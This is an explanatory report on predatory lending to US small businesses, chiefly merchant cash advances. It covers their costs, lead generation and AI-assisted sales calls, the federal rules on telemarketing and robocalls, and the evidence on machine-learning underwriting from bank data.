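# Predatory lending to small businesses through AI and algorithmic credit, and how it is governed

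## What small firms borrow, and when lending is predatory

Predatory lending to small businesses is the practice of advancing money to firms on deceptive, punishing or legally one-sided terms. In the United States, complaints center on online nonbank lenders, many of which serve firms that banks turn away. These lenders use software, most of it newer than the products they offer, to find likely borrowers, read their records, score them, set offers and debit their accounts. Lenders call the scoring step algorithmic underwriting, meaning that a statistical or machine-learning model decides, or helps decide, whether to lend, how much and on what terms. The software can bring credit to firms that never had it, but it can also spread bad products to more firms, faster.

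### The products and who sells them

The simplest product is a bank term loan, which the firm repays with interest over a fixed period. With a line of credit, the bank sets a limit and the firm pays interest only on what it draws. Community banks, usually defined as banks with less than $10 billion in assets, have long done well in this business. Levitin explains in *Predatory Small-Business Lending* (2025) that a loan committee that meets in person and knows the town can weigh facts that a formula leaves out. Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, based the article partly on an expert report for the State of California, which was defending its disclosure rules against a lawsuit from a funders' trade association. The article is the fullest legal survey of the market, but it presents one side's case.

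The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small firms, guarantees some bank loans. Its main program covers 85% of the loss on loans of up to $150,000 and 75% on larger loans, which can be up to $5 million. In return, the lender must keep its interest rate under a cap, which for variable-rate loans is 3 to 6.5 percentage points above a market index. Anyone who owns at least a fifth of the firm must guarantee the loan personally, and lenders usually also want collateral and two years in business. The cap protects borrowers, but it also excludes some of them because lenders will refuse firms that are too risky at the capped rate.

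A firm that bills its customers can also raise cash by selling its unpaid invoices at a discount. This is called factoring, and the buyer takes on the risk that the customers won't pay. A restaurant has almost nothing to factor, because its customers pay before they leave.

A merchant cash advance (MCA) is structured like factoring, except that the sales have not happened yet. The funder provides cash now in exchange for a fixed, larger sum from the firm's future sales, and collects it daily or weekly from the firm's bank account or card receipts. MCAs are the most common form of sales-based financing, in which repayment varies with the firm's sales. The contract describes the deal as a sale rather than a loan, which courts have sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

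Banks do not offer MCAs. They are offered by online lenders, including specialist funders such as Kapitus and Rapid Finance, and by platform lenders, which are marketplaces and payment companies that finance the merchants who sell through them. Providers' conduct varies widely. NPR (2026) reported that loan sharks offer MCAs, and that Amazon and PayPal offer them on milder terms.

### One advance in figures

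For example, a funder advances $50,000 to a restaurant with sales of $5,400 per business day, and in exchange the restaurant owes $65,000 from its future sales. The factor rate is the amount owed divided by the amount received, here 1.30. Levitin puts the usual range at 1.1 to 1.5, before fees. The factor rate does not depend on the repayment period, so the restaurant owes the extra $15,000 whether it repays in three months or a year.

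The funder debits $541.67 from the restaurant's bank account on each of 120 business days, a little under six months. That is about 10% of daily sales, and the funder takes it whether or not the restaurant has paid its staff and suppliers. Some MCAs take an actual percentage of each day's sales, so the debit shrinks on a slow day. In others, including the restaurant's, the funder estimates future sales once, at the start, and sets a fixed debit from that estimate. If the restaurant's sales drop to $4,000 a day, the debit is still $541.67, which is then 13.5% of sales.

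The owner also signs a personal guarantee, a promise to pay the firm's debt from personal assets. Suppose the restaurant closes after 60 debits, having paid $32,500 of the $65,000. Funders say that a firm that fails honestly owes nothing more. Levitin replies that the contracts also require the firm to stay in good standing, pay its taxes and keep up its insurance, which it cannot do without revenue, and that this breach makes the owner liable for the balance.

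The restaurant's terms are not extreme. In March, NPR (2026) described an Indiana business owner, whom it called Jane, who received an advance of just under $47,000 and agreed to pay back $72,500 through daily debits of $558. She would repay roughly $1.54 for every dollar she received, over about 130 debits if nothing interrupted them. Jane said the small daily payments "seem fine" until you start paying them. One borrower's account cannot show what is typical, but the restaurant's deal is cheaper than hers.

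### Why the bank says no

Lenders find it hard to predict whether a small firm will repay, and Levitin gives two reasons. The first is missing data. Credit bureaus cover businesses patchily, and different vendors hold different pieces of the data. Many small firms have no audited accounts, and many report their profits on the owner's tax return instead of filing their own. The smallest may lack even a business bank account, and a young firm has no track record. The second reason is that small firms differ too much from one another, which would make prediction hard even with perfect records. A model learns from large numbers of similar cases, but a ski shop, a dentist and a law firm that gets paid only when it wins earn money in different months and fail for different reasons.

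Lenders therefore look at the owner's credit. In an earlier round of the Federal Reserve's small-business survey, which Levitin cites, 88% of small employers had relied on the owner's personal credit score to obtain financing. Levitin argues that specialist online lenders assess the owner as a consumer, using a standard score that a computer can read in seconds, and have the owner guarantee the debt. In Levitin's view, this does not really solve the problem of judging a small firm.

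Small loans are also less attractive to banks because checking a $50,000 application costs a lot relative to what the loan will earn. Recent bank lending is consistent with this. Lenders made 2% fewer small-business loans in 2025 while the dollar total rose 4.7%, according to Federal Reserve data in PYMNTS's *Small-Business Lending Shifts to Fewer, Bigger Loans* (2026). The average loan therefore grew by nearly 7%. Inflation and a changing mix of borrowers could explain some of that increase, and the totals do not show which firms went without loans.

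### Where firms apply, and who approves them

The best evidence from borrowers comes from the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks' annual survey of small firms. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) uses answers from 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 employees, collected in the autumn of 2025. This is a convenience sample because business and civic groups passed the survey on and firms chose whether to reply. The Reserve Banks weight the answers to match census data, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes a firm willing to reply.

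Among firms that sought a loan, line of credit or cash advance, the share applying to an online lender rose from 17% in the 2020 survey to 29% in the 2025 survey. Online lenders are now slightly ahead of small banks, which drew 28% of applicants, but large banks still drew the most, at 41%. Of applicants with middling or poor credit scores, 49% applied to an online lender, compared with 19% of those with good scores (720 or more on the owner's personal score, or 80 or more on a business score).

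Online applicants gave reasons for choosing a lender that match the difficulties firms have at banks. Speed influenced 64% of them, the chance of being funded influenced 49%, and 28% had already been turned down elsewhere. Only 18% mentioned cost. Bank applicants mostly went where they already had a relationship.

Small banks gave 57% of their applicants the full amount they asked for, compared with 43% at large banks and 38% at online lenders. But online lenders rejected only 23% of applicants outright, compared with 31% at large banks, even though the online lenders' applicants were riskier. They did this partly by offering firms less than they had asked for. The gap was wider between products, with 12% of applicants rejected for a merchant cash advance and 40% for an SBA loan or credit line.

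deBanked's *Seven Percent of Small Businesses Use MCAs on a Regular Basis* (2026) reports that about 7% of employer firms use MCAs regularly, up from 6% a year earlier, though a one-point rise in a sample of this kind may mean little. Estimates of the share that apply for one depend on how the question is asked. When the Reserve Banks asked all firms which products they had sought, 8% named an MCA. When they asked more detailed questions of firms that had sought a loan, credit line or advance, 12% of them named an MCA, which is under 5% of all firms. Levitin multiplied the 8% (the 2023 survey had the same figure) by 5.5 million small employers to estimate that about 440,000 firms apply each year. The detailed questions would put the number closer to 250,000.

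### How much money is involved

Nobody publishes an official count of merchant cash advances (MCAs). The latest estimates used by a regulator are $8.6 billion for 2014 and $19 billion for 2019, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-credit agency, used and Levitin repeats. The 2019 figure equals about 3% of the $645 billion in small-business loans that banks provided that year, and nearly half of what online lenders provided.

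Newer figures come from market-research companies and differ widely. For 2024, GII Research's *Merchant Cash Advance* gives $18.6 billion worldwide and $5.1 billion in the United States, while Market Research Future's *Merchant Cash Advance Market Summary* gives $30.7 billion worldwide. *Merchant Cash Advances*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, quotes a global total of $19.65 billion for 2025. GII's American figure is about a quarter of the 2019 estimate. The Reserve Banks see the product holding steady or growing, so a drop that large is hard to believe unless GII is measuring something narrower. For scale, PayPal alone provided $2.2 billion to small businesses in 2025, according to deBanked's *Stripe Capital Originated 81,000 MCAs and Business Loans in 2025* (2026), though that total is for its business loan program.

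The $19 billion estimate is therefore still the one to use, with its date attached. The total has probably grown since then, as Selyukh (2026), in *He expected a small-business loan. It turned out to be a trap*, calls MCAs the country's fastest-growing source of small-business funding. The CFPB's revised Section 1071 rule, which requires lenders to report data on small-business credit applications, will not provide better data because it excludes MCAs (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB finalizes revised 1071 rule*, 2026).

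### Expensive or predatory

Levitin defines predatory lending as lending with "deceptive terms, high costs, onerous repayment provisions, or waivers of legal process". Read literally, this makes any high-cost loan predatory, even one priced exactly to the borrower's risk. That seems too broad, and Levitin is more careful when discussing pricing. There, Levitin attributes some of the cost of online credit to the risk of lending to weak firms and some to the lender's power over borrowers with no other source of credit.

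Outsiders usually can't tell from the price alone whether the restaurant is paying for risk or being gouged, because they rarely see the funder's loss rates. Suppose a funder makes many such advances at the same factor rate of 1.30, and every firm that fails does so halfway through repayment. If 5% of the firms fail, the funder collects an average of $63,375 per advance, or $13,375 more than it paid out. If 40% fail, it collects $52,000, leaving $2,000 to cover commissions, staff and the cost of the funder's own money.

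Levitin suspects gouging on economic grounds. An owner who has been refused loans and needs cash this week finally gets an offer. The owner accepts it because looking further takes time, will probably fail, and may mean losing the offer. Lenders can expect this, so each can charge as if it had no competitors, however many there are. In 1971, the economist Peter Diamond showed more generally that prices settle at the monopoly level when searching is burdensome enough for buyers.

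The survey gives the argument some support, since so few online applicants chose their lender on cost. But only 84% of the firms that an online lender approved took the money, the lowest share for any type of lender. Some of the others must have had an alternative or decided they were better off without the financing. Captivity looks common among these borrowers but not universal, and nobody has measured how much it adds to the price.

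The other parts of the definition do not require knowing the funder's losses. If a salesperson lets the restaurant's owner believe that the 30% markup is a yearly interest rate, that is deception whatever the price. If sales halve to $2,700 a day and the funder refuses to lower the debit, it now takes a fifth of the restaurant's sales, and the repayment terms have become onerous. A funder may also have the owner sign a confession of judgment, a document that lets it obtain a court judgment without a trial. By signing, the owner gives up, before any dispute exists, the chance to contest the debt. A high price is a reason to look for these practices, and it does more damage where they are present.

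Most American credit protections cover only consumers. The federal rules on disclosing the cost of credit, debt collection and confessions of judgment do not apply to business borrowing, even when the owner has personally guaranteed it. Two general federal laws do cover business credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, though Levitin found only two instances of the Commission using that ban against business lenders.

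## How borrowers are found and sold to

An online advance typically begins with a lead, a record of someone who might want money. The record may hold only a phone number, or it may include a firm's revenue and its owner's credit score. Lenders and brokers gather some leads through their own advertising and buy the rest.

### From a web form to a signature

Seek Capital, a Los Angeles company, promised loans and credit lines to new business owners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it in November 2024. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), Seek only applied for credit cards in the owners' names, then billed them 10% of the combined credit limits plus other fees. Seek was not a lender, but a seller of merchant cash advances (MCAs) could find and sign customers the same way.

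Seek advertised on Google, Facebook and Instagram, and one Google ad promised a business loan in two hours. It also bought inquiries from lead generators, websites that collect and sell people's details. The sites asked how much money the owner wanted, how long the firm had operated, what it earned, and the owner's approximate credit score. Seek paid between $2.50 and $15.50 per inquiry, depending on the score. The owner then received an email offering congratulations on being "pre-approved", followed by a call from a salesperson.

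During the call, the salesperson sent a contract for electronic signature and often pressed the owner to sign before hanging up. When one man said he was driving and could not read it, the salesperson told him he didn't need to. A woman who asked for time to read the contract was told she would lose the financing. If owners ended the call without signing, Seek kept calling until they signed.

A single form can also reach many sellers. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, tested this with consumer health insurance, where lead generators work in much the same way. They submitted test profiles to lead sites and received 8,214 calls from 1,240 callers, an average of 281 per phone line. On 78% of the lines, calls started within minutes. The researchers also bought 400 leads from three sellers and could buy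 back their own. Buyers mostly needed only a valid credit card, and some records contained invented details, such as a person's income. Calls continued a year later, despite opt-outs. The number of calls may well differ for business loans, but lead sellers have the same reason to sell each lead more than once.

### Public filings, brokers and commissions

A business owner can become a sales lead without filling in a form. A funder that takes a claim on a firm's assets normally files a notice with the state to alert other creditors. This notice is called a UCC-1, after the Uniform Commercial Code. Anyone can search these notices, and data sellers turn them into call lists. Some funders file through an agent, which hides the funder's name from rivals but still reveals the borrower's.

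Such a notice is a good lead for a broker because it suggests that the firm has already taken expensive financing and may soon need more. If the restaurant's funder files when it pays out the $50,000, other brokers could be calling the owner to sell a second advance while most of the 120 debits are still to come.

The broker takes the owner's application to one or more funders, and the funder that makes the deal pays a commission, usually a percentage of the advance. At an illustrative 10%, the restaurant's $50,000 advance would earn the broker $5,000. Persuading the owner to take $80,000 would earn $8,000, and advising against borrowing would earn nothing. An honest broker can save an owner weeks of searching, but the commission rewards brokers for speed, persistence and larger advances rather than for finding a low price.

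### The offers that reached Joshua Esnard

Joshua Esnard runs The Cut Buddy, a North Carolina firm that sells grooming tools, most of them made in China. When US tariffs rose in 2025, the firm's tariff bills came to roughly $800,000, more than five times what he would normally budget. NPR's *A shadowy industry is helping small businesses pay tariffs* (2026) described strangers contacting him by text, phone and WhatsApp to offer $350,000, $768,000 or up to $900,000, with approval in an hour and the money in a day. One caller rang three times in a row, and one sender asked, "Are you ignoring me ???" After Esnard installed an app to block spam calls, his father started to get the pitches.

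Other owners had similar experiences. A Virginia handbag maker received five calls and texts a day, and an Ohio importer of sneaker-care products received more than a hundred emailed pitches in a few weeks. Of the senders NPR checked against public records, some were real people at real firms, while others had links to unregistered companies or to websites that used stock photos as staff portraits. NPR left messages for lenders who had pitched Esnard and got one reply, which asked how NPR had got the lender's information. NPR did not establish how the senders had got Esnard's information.

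Esnard took three MCAs totaling $950,000 and, with fees, owed more than $1.2 million, a factor rate of at least 1.26, slightly below the restaurant's 1.30. In one week the three funders withdrew $9,286, $7,381 and $13,500. Together, that was about a quarter of the firm's average weekly sales, based on revenue of $6 million a year. The Cut Buddy had its highest annual revenue ever, but tariffs and debt payments used up the profit. Esnard fired consultants and skipped a paycheck.

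Esnard tried to refinance through the SBA, but the agency had stopped accepting applications to refinance MCAs. The Business Consortium Fund, a nonprofit that had lent to the firm before, eventually turned the debt into a five-year loan. Few owners have such a lender to go back to. The sales messages were not the only cause of the debt, since the tariffs created Esnard's need for cash, but they advertised the fastest and most expensive kind of financing to an owner with goods stuck at the port.

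### What AI does in the sales office

In the funders' trade press, deBanked's *Getting Your Reps to Perform at the Ultimate Level?* (2026) describes Ava, a voice model that the brokerage Dynamic Capital uses to train its sales staff. Ava plays a business owner on practice calls, with difficulty settings from easy to "impossible", then scores the salesperson and suggests improvements. Managers can read transcripts of every session. The brokerage's chief executive, Steven Edisis, also uses Ava to teach staff how to interrupt customers, because a clumsy interruption on a real call can lose a sale or bring a bad review. Staff can therefore use Ava to practise pressuring customers as well as explaining things clearly.

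In March 2025, deBanked reported that Cheryl Tibbs, who owns an Atlanta brokerage, uses AI agents that can call leads or question them by online chat at three in the morning. The chat agent can text the person a link to the full application or book an appointment. Tibbs values the speed because owners become hard to reach if nobody calls them within three to five minutes.

Tibbs also built BrokerBuddy, a bot trained on the guidelines of most of the lenders the brokerage works with. An employee types in a customer's credit score, time in business and planned purchase, and asks what else to find out and which lender is likely to approve the deal. The bot could save an owner from applying to lenders likely to reject them. But the lender most likely to approve a deal is not necessarily the cheapest, and in Tibbs's example the employee doesn't ask about price. Tibbs leaves the final match to human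 judgment, since an owner who asks for cash may be better off with equipment financing.

These accounts come from people who like the tools or sell them, and they include no figures on how many more owners sign. Hiring salespeople still matters. LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, reported in 2025 that its small-business lending volume had risen 40% in a year. Its chief executive credited a larger sales force, though the company also uses AI throughout.

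AI voices may also have reached people who never asked for a loan. *A 30 Million Call Loan Scam Hit My Phone Every Day* (Kantra, 2026) describes months of daily calls about a business loan application that Kantra had never made. The caller claimed to be a "senior loan specialist" who needed only a few details to approve $60,000 to $250,000. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that the campaign made 30 million calls in March 2026 from at least 20,000 numbers. Kantra judged that AI had generated the voices, including their pauses and "ums", but did not name the company behind the calls or say what happened to people who called back. The campaign may have been a way to collect personal data rather than to make loans.

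### Does AI seek out firms in trouble?

Software could use public filings, answers on web forms and bank records to rank firms by how badly they need cash, but neither deBanked nor Kantra describes anyone doing this. Tibbs's agents follow up with people who have already filled in a form, while the loan robocalls went out so widely that they reached people with no interest in borrowing.

The existing evidence of targeting involves simpler tools. The FTC alleged that Seek used lead generators to target people with lower credit scores, which took only a question on a web form, and that its salespeople then told these people to find a co-signer with a better score. Seek estimated that co-signers made up 20% of its customers.

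Funders can also target a whole industry in difficulty. In the NPR interview *President Trump just implemented new tariffs. How are small businesses coping?*, Elliott and Selyukh discussed pitches that opened by guessing that the owner was struggling to pay a tariff. When Esnard raised the subject at a meeting of about a dozen owners, the others said they received such offers every day. Anyone who had a list of importers and followed the news could write such a pitch. Funders pursued shops in the Great Recession and music venues during the pandemic lockdowns, so the practice is older than the current tools.

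AI probably makes such campaigns cheaper and quicker to run, but that is an inference. Better evidence would be records from a funder or list seller showing that a model scores firms on signs of distress, such as overdrafts, and that the scores are used to choose whom to call.

### What callers may and may not do

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule is the main federal rule on sales calls to businesses. From 1995 it exempted nearly all of these calls, except those selling office and cleaning supplies. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) narrowed the exemption from May 16, 2024, so callers may no longer misrepresent what they are selling to a business or make false statements to get the sale. A broker who tells the restaurant over the phone that its 30% markup is a yearly rate now breaks the rule.

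Callers who are relentless but honest do not break the FTC's amended telemarketing rule. The rule is narrower than the FTC's announcement, which spoke of banning deceptive and abusive practices in all calls to businesses. The do-not-call registry, the ban on prerecorded sales calls and the limits on calling hours still do not protect businesses. Callers also do not have to keep records of business calls, though the FTC named identifying the caller as one of the main obstacles to enforcement.

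Funders disagreed about the change. The Revenue Based Finance Coalition, a trade group, argued that the FTC Act already bans deception and that any new rule should cover only the most common small-business scams, such as fake invoices. The FTC answered that scammers switch products easily, and that the rule would let it seek civil penalties and money for victims. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had limited its power to recover money under the FTC Act alone. Rapid Finance supported the change and complained that debt-settlement firms were calling its customers. It had a commercial interest, since a customer who settles a debt usually pays the funder less.

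AI voices come under a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under that law, even if it converses like a live agent. A caller who uses one therefore needs the recipient's prior consent, in writing for a sales call, and must identify the business responsible and offer a way to opt out. The ruling covers outgoing calls, so it does not affect an AI receptionist that answers the phone. It also does not require consent for AI-written text, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) pointed out. The FCC (2024) later proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules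 for them.

This protection depends on the type of phone line called. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order, lists residential lines, wireless numbers and certain other lines. That list includes the restaurant owner's cell phone but probably not the restaurant's ordinary landline. The draft would also let callers choose a single channel for opting out, whereas the current rule allows any reasonable method.

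Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* reports a suit against a mortgage lender over calls to consumers. At $500 each, the 30 million loan calls of March 2026 could in theory lead to $15 billion in damages if every one reached a protected number without consent, but that threat does little to deter callers who can't be identified.

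Consent is the weak point because an owner may give it to a whole list of companies by submitting one web form. The FCC tried to close what it called the "lead generator loophole" by requiring separate consent for each seller, as Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* explains. The rule never took effect because a federal appeals court struck it down on January 24, 2025, three days before the compliance deadline, according to *11th Circuit Vacates FCC’s One-to-One TCPA Consent Rule* (2025). Compliance guides that still list it as binding are wrong. The judges held that the FCC had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Appeals court strikes down FCC telemarketing robocall rule that required specific consent* (2025) reported.

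### How the Seek case ended

The FTC used its telemarketing rule against Seek within months of extending it. Hudson Cook's *Federal Trade Commission sues business financing company for allegedly misleading consumers* called such claims unusual where the customers are businesses. According to the FTC, a preliminary injunction then barred Seek from contacting anyone whose information it had obtained before February 20, 2025.

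In September 2025 the court found that Seek and its founder, Roy Ferman, had violated the FTC Act and the telemarketing rule by misrepresenting their relationships with lenders, their fees, the financing terms and the effect on customers' credit scores. The final order, which settled the case, permanently bans Seek and Ferman from business financing and imposes a judgment of $48,280,328, according to the FTC. Part of the judgment is suspended because they cannot pay in full. The complaint alleged that Seek took more than $37 million from well over 5,000 customers over three years. Seek violated the telemarketing rule by misleading customers, and the rule would not have stopped its salespeople from calling a business repeatedly until the owner signed if they had told the truth.

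## How automated systems score a small firm

When an owner applies for money, the lender usually asks for the firm's recent bank records. The owner either uploads statements or lets a data company read the account directly. Software turns the records into a few dozen numbers, a model uses them to estimate the chance of default, and the lender makes offers to applicants whose estimate falls below a cutoff. Lenders call this cash-flow underwriting. Marketplaces that lend to their merchants can score them without bank records, using their sales through the marketplace's own site.

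Vendors sell the same tools to MCA funders. DecisionLogic, which sells live checks of bank accounts, urges funders in *How Data and Technology Are Transforming MCA Lending in 2026* (2026) to approve and pay out in hours instead of days. The piece is advertising and includes no test of whether the decisions are good.

### What the software reads

*Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the process. The study, by New York University researchers and FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new data and technology in lending, uses records from two online lenders that asked to remain anonymous. The first lender collected three months of bank data through Plaid, which connects to accounts with the owner's permission, and its scoring was highly automated. The second collected six months through Ocrolus, which turns bank statements into data,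 and had an underwriter look at each case.

The restaurant's sales of $5,400 per business day would appear as deposits of about $113,000 in a month with 21 business days, a little below the $131,000 average among the two lenders' borrowers. The software also calculates the average balance, how much deposits and balances swing, how often the account ended below $1,000 or below zero, and how many payments failed for lack of funds. It flags daily debits, which usually mean that the firm is already repaying an MCA. One feature subtracts newly borrowed money from deposits. Without it, sales would appear 44% higher in the month the restaurant received its $50,000 advance.

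The hard part is working out what each transaction is. A consumer's paycheck usually has a recognizable label, but a monthly Zelle transfer into a firm's account could be a client's fee, a loan or the owner's own money. In *CADENCE*, Wu and Huang (2026) describe how Slope, the small-business lender they work for, deals with this. In Slope's data, about a third of the dollars coming into accounts are generic transfers, and these make up at least half of the incoming money for one firm in three.

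At Slope, a language model first labels each transaction with the other party, the type of payment and the channel. A second, much smaller model then processes all the payments between the firm and one other party in order. It estimates how likely the next payment is on each of the following 200 days, how large it will be, and whether the payments have stopped. These estimates replace cruder ones in Slope's model for predicting default, where recurring payments account for more than half of the total influence. In the restaurant's account, a system like this could identify the payroll, the rent and the $541.67 debit, and it could use the language model's general knowledge that such a debit continues until the advance is repaid.

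Slope's older software looked for payments at fixed intervals, so it treated payroll on the 1st and 15th as a noisy two-week cycle. It also needed several cycles to recognize a pattern. In live use, it underestimated some firms' revenue and missed new revenue streams. A young firm that had just won a regular customer could therefore look weaker than it was.

### How much bank data improves the prediction

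Howell and her colleagues had data on 38,021 loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on, and 17% were defaults. They counted a loan as a default if the lender wrote it off, if it was more than 60 days late, or if the lender had granted forbearance and changed its terms.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a machine-learning model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. One version used the owner's personal credit score, the firm's age, size and industry, and a few other basic facts. The other added the bank data. They trained both versions on 80% of the loans, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this on 100 resampled sets.

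They compared the two versions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulted loan as riskier than a randomly chosen repaid one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Borrowers | AUC without bank data | AUC with bank data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.652 | 0.663 | 0.011 |
| Owner's credit score 700 or more | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.012 |
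| Owner's credit score under 700 | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.015 |
| Firm under five years old | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.009 |
| Score under 700 and firm under five years old | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.023 |

(The gains are rounded separately, so some differ slightly from the gap between the columns.)

Across all borrowers, adding the bank data let the model put about 11 more pairs in every thousand in the right order, a small but statistically solid gain. The gain was about twice as large for low-score owners of young firms, whom lenders find hardest to judge. But even with the bank data, the model ranked those owners less accurately (0.622) than the model without it ranked borrowers in general (0.652), partly because people with similar credit scores are harder to tell apart.

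The study's simpler regressions explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in who defaulted, even with the bank data. Such figures tend to be low when the outcome is yes or no, but these results fit Levitin's point that small firms fail for very different reasons.

A two-page summary of the study, FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus*, describes the added signal as substantial and puts the AUC gain at almost 2%. Plaid, which sells this kind of data, helped fund the study, along with Visa and a federal agency for minority-owned businesses. Calling the signal substantial is still reasonable from a lender's point of view, because a small improvement in ranking can be worth a lot across thousands of loans. When Slope swapped its new payment forecasts into its default model, a standard measure of how well the model separates good loans from bad rose by just 4.8%. But the approval rate rose by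 18.2% at the same loss rate, and losses fell by 13.1% at the same approval rate, according to Wu and Huang. These results come from Slope's test of its own product against an older one it had built.

*AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports much bigger gains from a scoring system for small firms in Malaysia, where adding bank data raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.806. However, its comparison model used only facts from the application form, whereas the American one already had the owner's credit score, so bank data could improve it more. The study also had only 611 applicants, 93 of whom had a history of default, and tested the model on 245. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is decades old, performed best. It beat the random forest and two other machine-learning models, whose best score was 0.680, because the more flexible models need more examples to learn from.

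When Howell and her colleagues added the bank data, low-score owners made up 63.5% of the tenth of borrowers whose predicted risk fell most and 17.5% of the tenth whose risk rose most, a ratio of 3.6. For low-score owners of young firms, the ratio was 7.6. Some of this is mechanical, since adding any new information makes a model rely less on the credit score. The ratios describe changed predictions about people who already had loans, so they do not show that anyone gained access to credit. Who gains by race and gender, which lenders may not use in these decisions, is a separate question.

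### What default rate a funder can afford

A lender still has to decide how much risk to accept, and that depends largely on the price of its product. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that the restaurant will close halfway through its 120 debits. A bank would refuse the restaurant, but an MCA funder has less reason to because it charges more.

If the restaurant repays in full, the funder gains $15,000. If the debits stop after 60 days, the funder has collected $32,500 of the $50,000 it paid out, so it loses $17,500. It breaks even at the default rate *p* where the gains and losses cancel:

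15,000 × (1 − *p*) = 17,500 × *p*, so *p* = 15,000 ÷ 32,500, or about 46%.

So nearly half of such restaurants could fail halfway through repayment and the funder would still get its money back, before the cost of its own funds, commissions and overhead. The 10% broker's commission in the earlier example would cost $5,000 whether or not the restaurant repaid, and would lower the break-even failure rate to about 31%. Anything the funder recovered from the owner's personal guarantee would raise that rate again.

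The same calculation works for any advance. If *f* is the factor rate and *s* is the share of the debt collected before a firm fails, the break-even default rate before costs is (*f* − 1) ÷ (*f* × (1 − *s*)). For firms that fail halfway through repayment, it is 18% at a factor rate of 1.1 and 67% at 1.5, the two ends of Levitin's usual range. It would be about 8% if the restaurant's $50,000 advance cost only $2,000.

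The timing of a default also matters, because by the 93rd debit the funder has collected more than it advanced. A restaurant that closes on day 100 has defaulted, but the funder has still made about $4,000 before costs.

None of this proves that funders accept such losses. But a funder that maximizes profit will approve any applicant whose predicted risk is below its break-even rate. Better prediction helps it find that rate precisely, and the rate can be higher than most owners would accept if they knew it.

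### Repayment and affordability

The default models described here are trained on whether past loans were repaid. A loan counts as a success if the money came back, even if the owner skipped paychecks, paid suppliers late or took another advance to repay it. Joshua Esnard's advances, which a nonprofit lender eventually replaced with a five-year loan, would normally appear in the funders' records as repaid. A model trained on those records would score similar firms as good risks.

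Lenders' and borrowers' interests overlap. Howell and colleagues point out that a model that detects hidden risk can keep owners out of loans they would probably fail to repay, sparing them damaged credit and debt collectors. These benefits are greatest when the lender loses money on almost every default. They shrink as the price of the loan rises, because the lender can then afford to approve firms it expects to fail.

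An affordability test would begin with the firm's costs. Suppose the restaurant spends 92% of its sales on food, staff, rent and other bills, which leaves $432 a day. The debit is $541.67, so the restaurant falls short by about $110 every business day, or roughly $13,200 over the 120 debits. It can cover the shortfall with part of the $50,000 it has just borrowed. The model then records a success because the funder gets every payment, even though the restaurant has spent more than a quarter of the advance on repaying it. If sales dropped to $4,000 a day and costs fell in proportion, the total shortfall would be about $26,600.

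A proper test would therefore check whether the firm can make the payments after wages, suppliers, rent, tax and existing debts, both from its ordinary income and in a month as bad as the worst in its records. It would also compare the $15,000 cost with what the owner expects to earn from the money. Borrowing for an oven that lets the restaurant serve more customers might pass, while an advance to cover last month's rent probably would not.

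The bank account already contains most of the information needed to answer the first two questions. Slope's system forecasts payroll, rent and debt payments, and Wu and Huang describe underwriting as largely a matter of ability to pay. But they judge the system by approvals and losses, the results that matter to Slope. A lender could instead follow borrowers after the loan and train its model on whether they were still in business a year later, had more overdrafts, or had borrowed again to repay the loan. Even that would not show that credit had made them better off, since a firm that does well after borrowing might have done well without it.

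A more aggressive seller could use the same forecasts of when a firm's daily debits will end to time a broker's call with the next offer, though Wu and Huang describe no such use.

### Firms the models have never seen

Lenders can observe repayment only on the loans they make. The two lenders in the FinRegLab study received 162,818 applications and made 44,196 loans. Both required at least a year in business, and their minimum personal credit scores were 600 and 660. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about firms below those limits, many of which get financing from merchant cash advance funders.

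The lenders had also used bank data to choose their borrowers. Overdrafts and low or negative balances were about five times as common among applicants as among the firms that got loans. Failed payments predicted default poorly in the regressions, perhaps because hardly any of the firms that got loans had them. Bank data might be more useful for screening all applicants than the study's modest gains suggest, but confirming that would require lending to some of the firms the lenders rejected.

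The study's loans were also a different product, costing an average of 16% a year and running for about three years. At that rate, a $50,000 loan would take about $1,760 a month, while the restaurant's debits take about $11,400. A firm that can manage the smaller payment may not survive the larger one, so a model trained on term loans is little help in predicting which firms can handle an MCA.

Predictions also become less accurate as conditions change, a problem modelers call drift. The study's loans date from 2015 to early 2024, and the researchers split them at random, so the training and test sets covered the same years. That is a sensible way to measure what bank data add, but it does not test how a model built before a shock performs after one. An importer with excellent records in 2024 could have struggled once its tariff bills multiplied in 2025. Bank data reflect such changes sooner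 than credit scores do, but only after the firm's cash flow has begun to change.

### Forged statements and the right to share data

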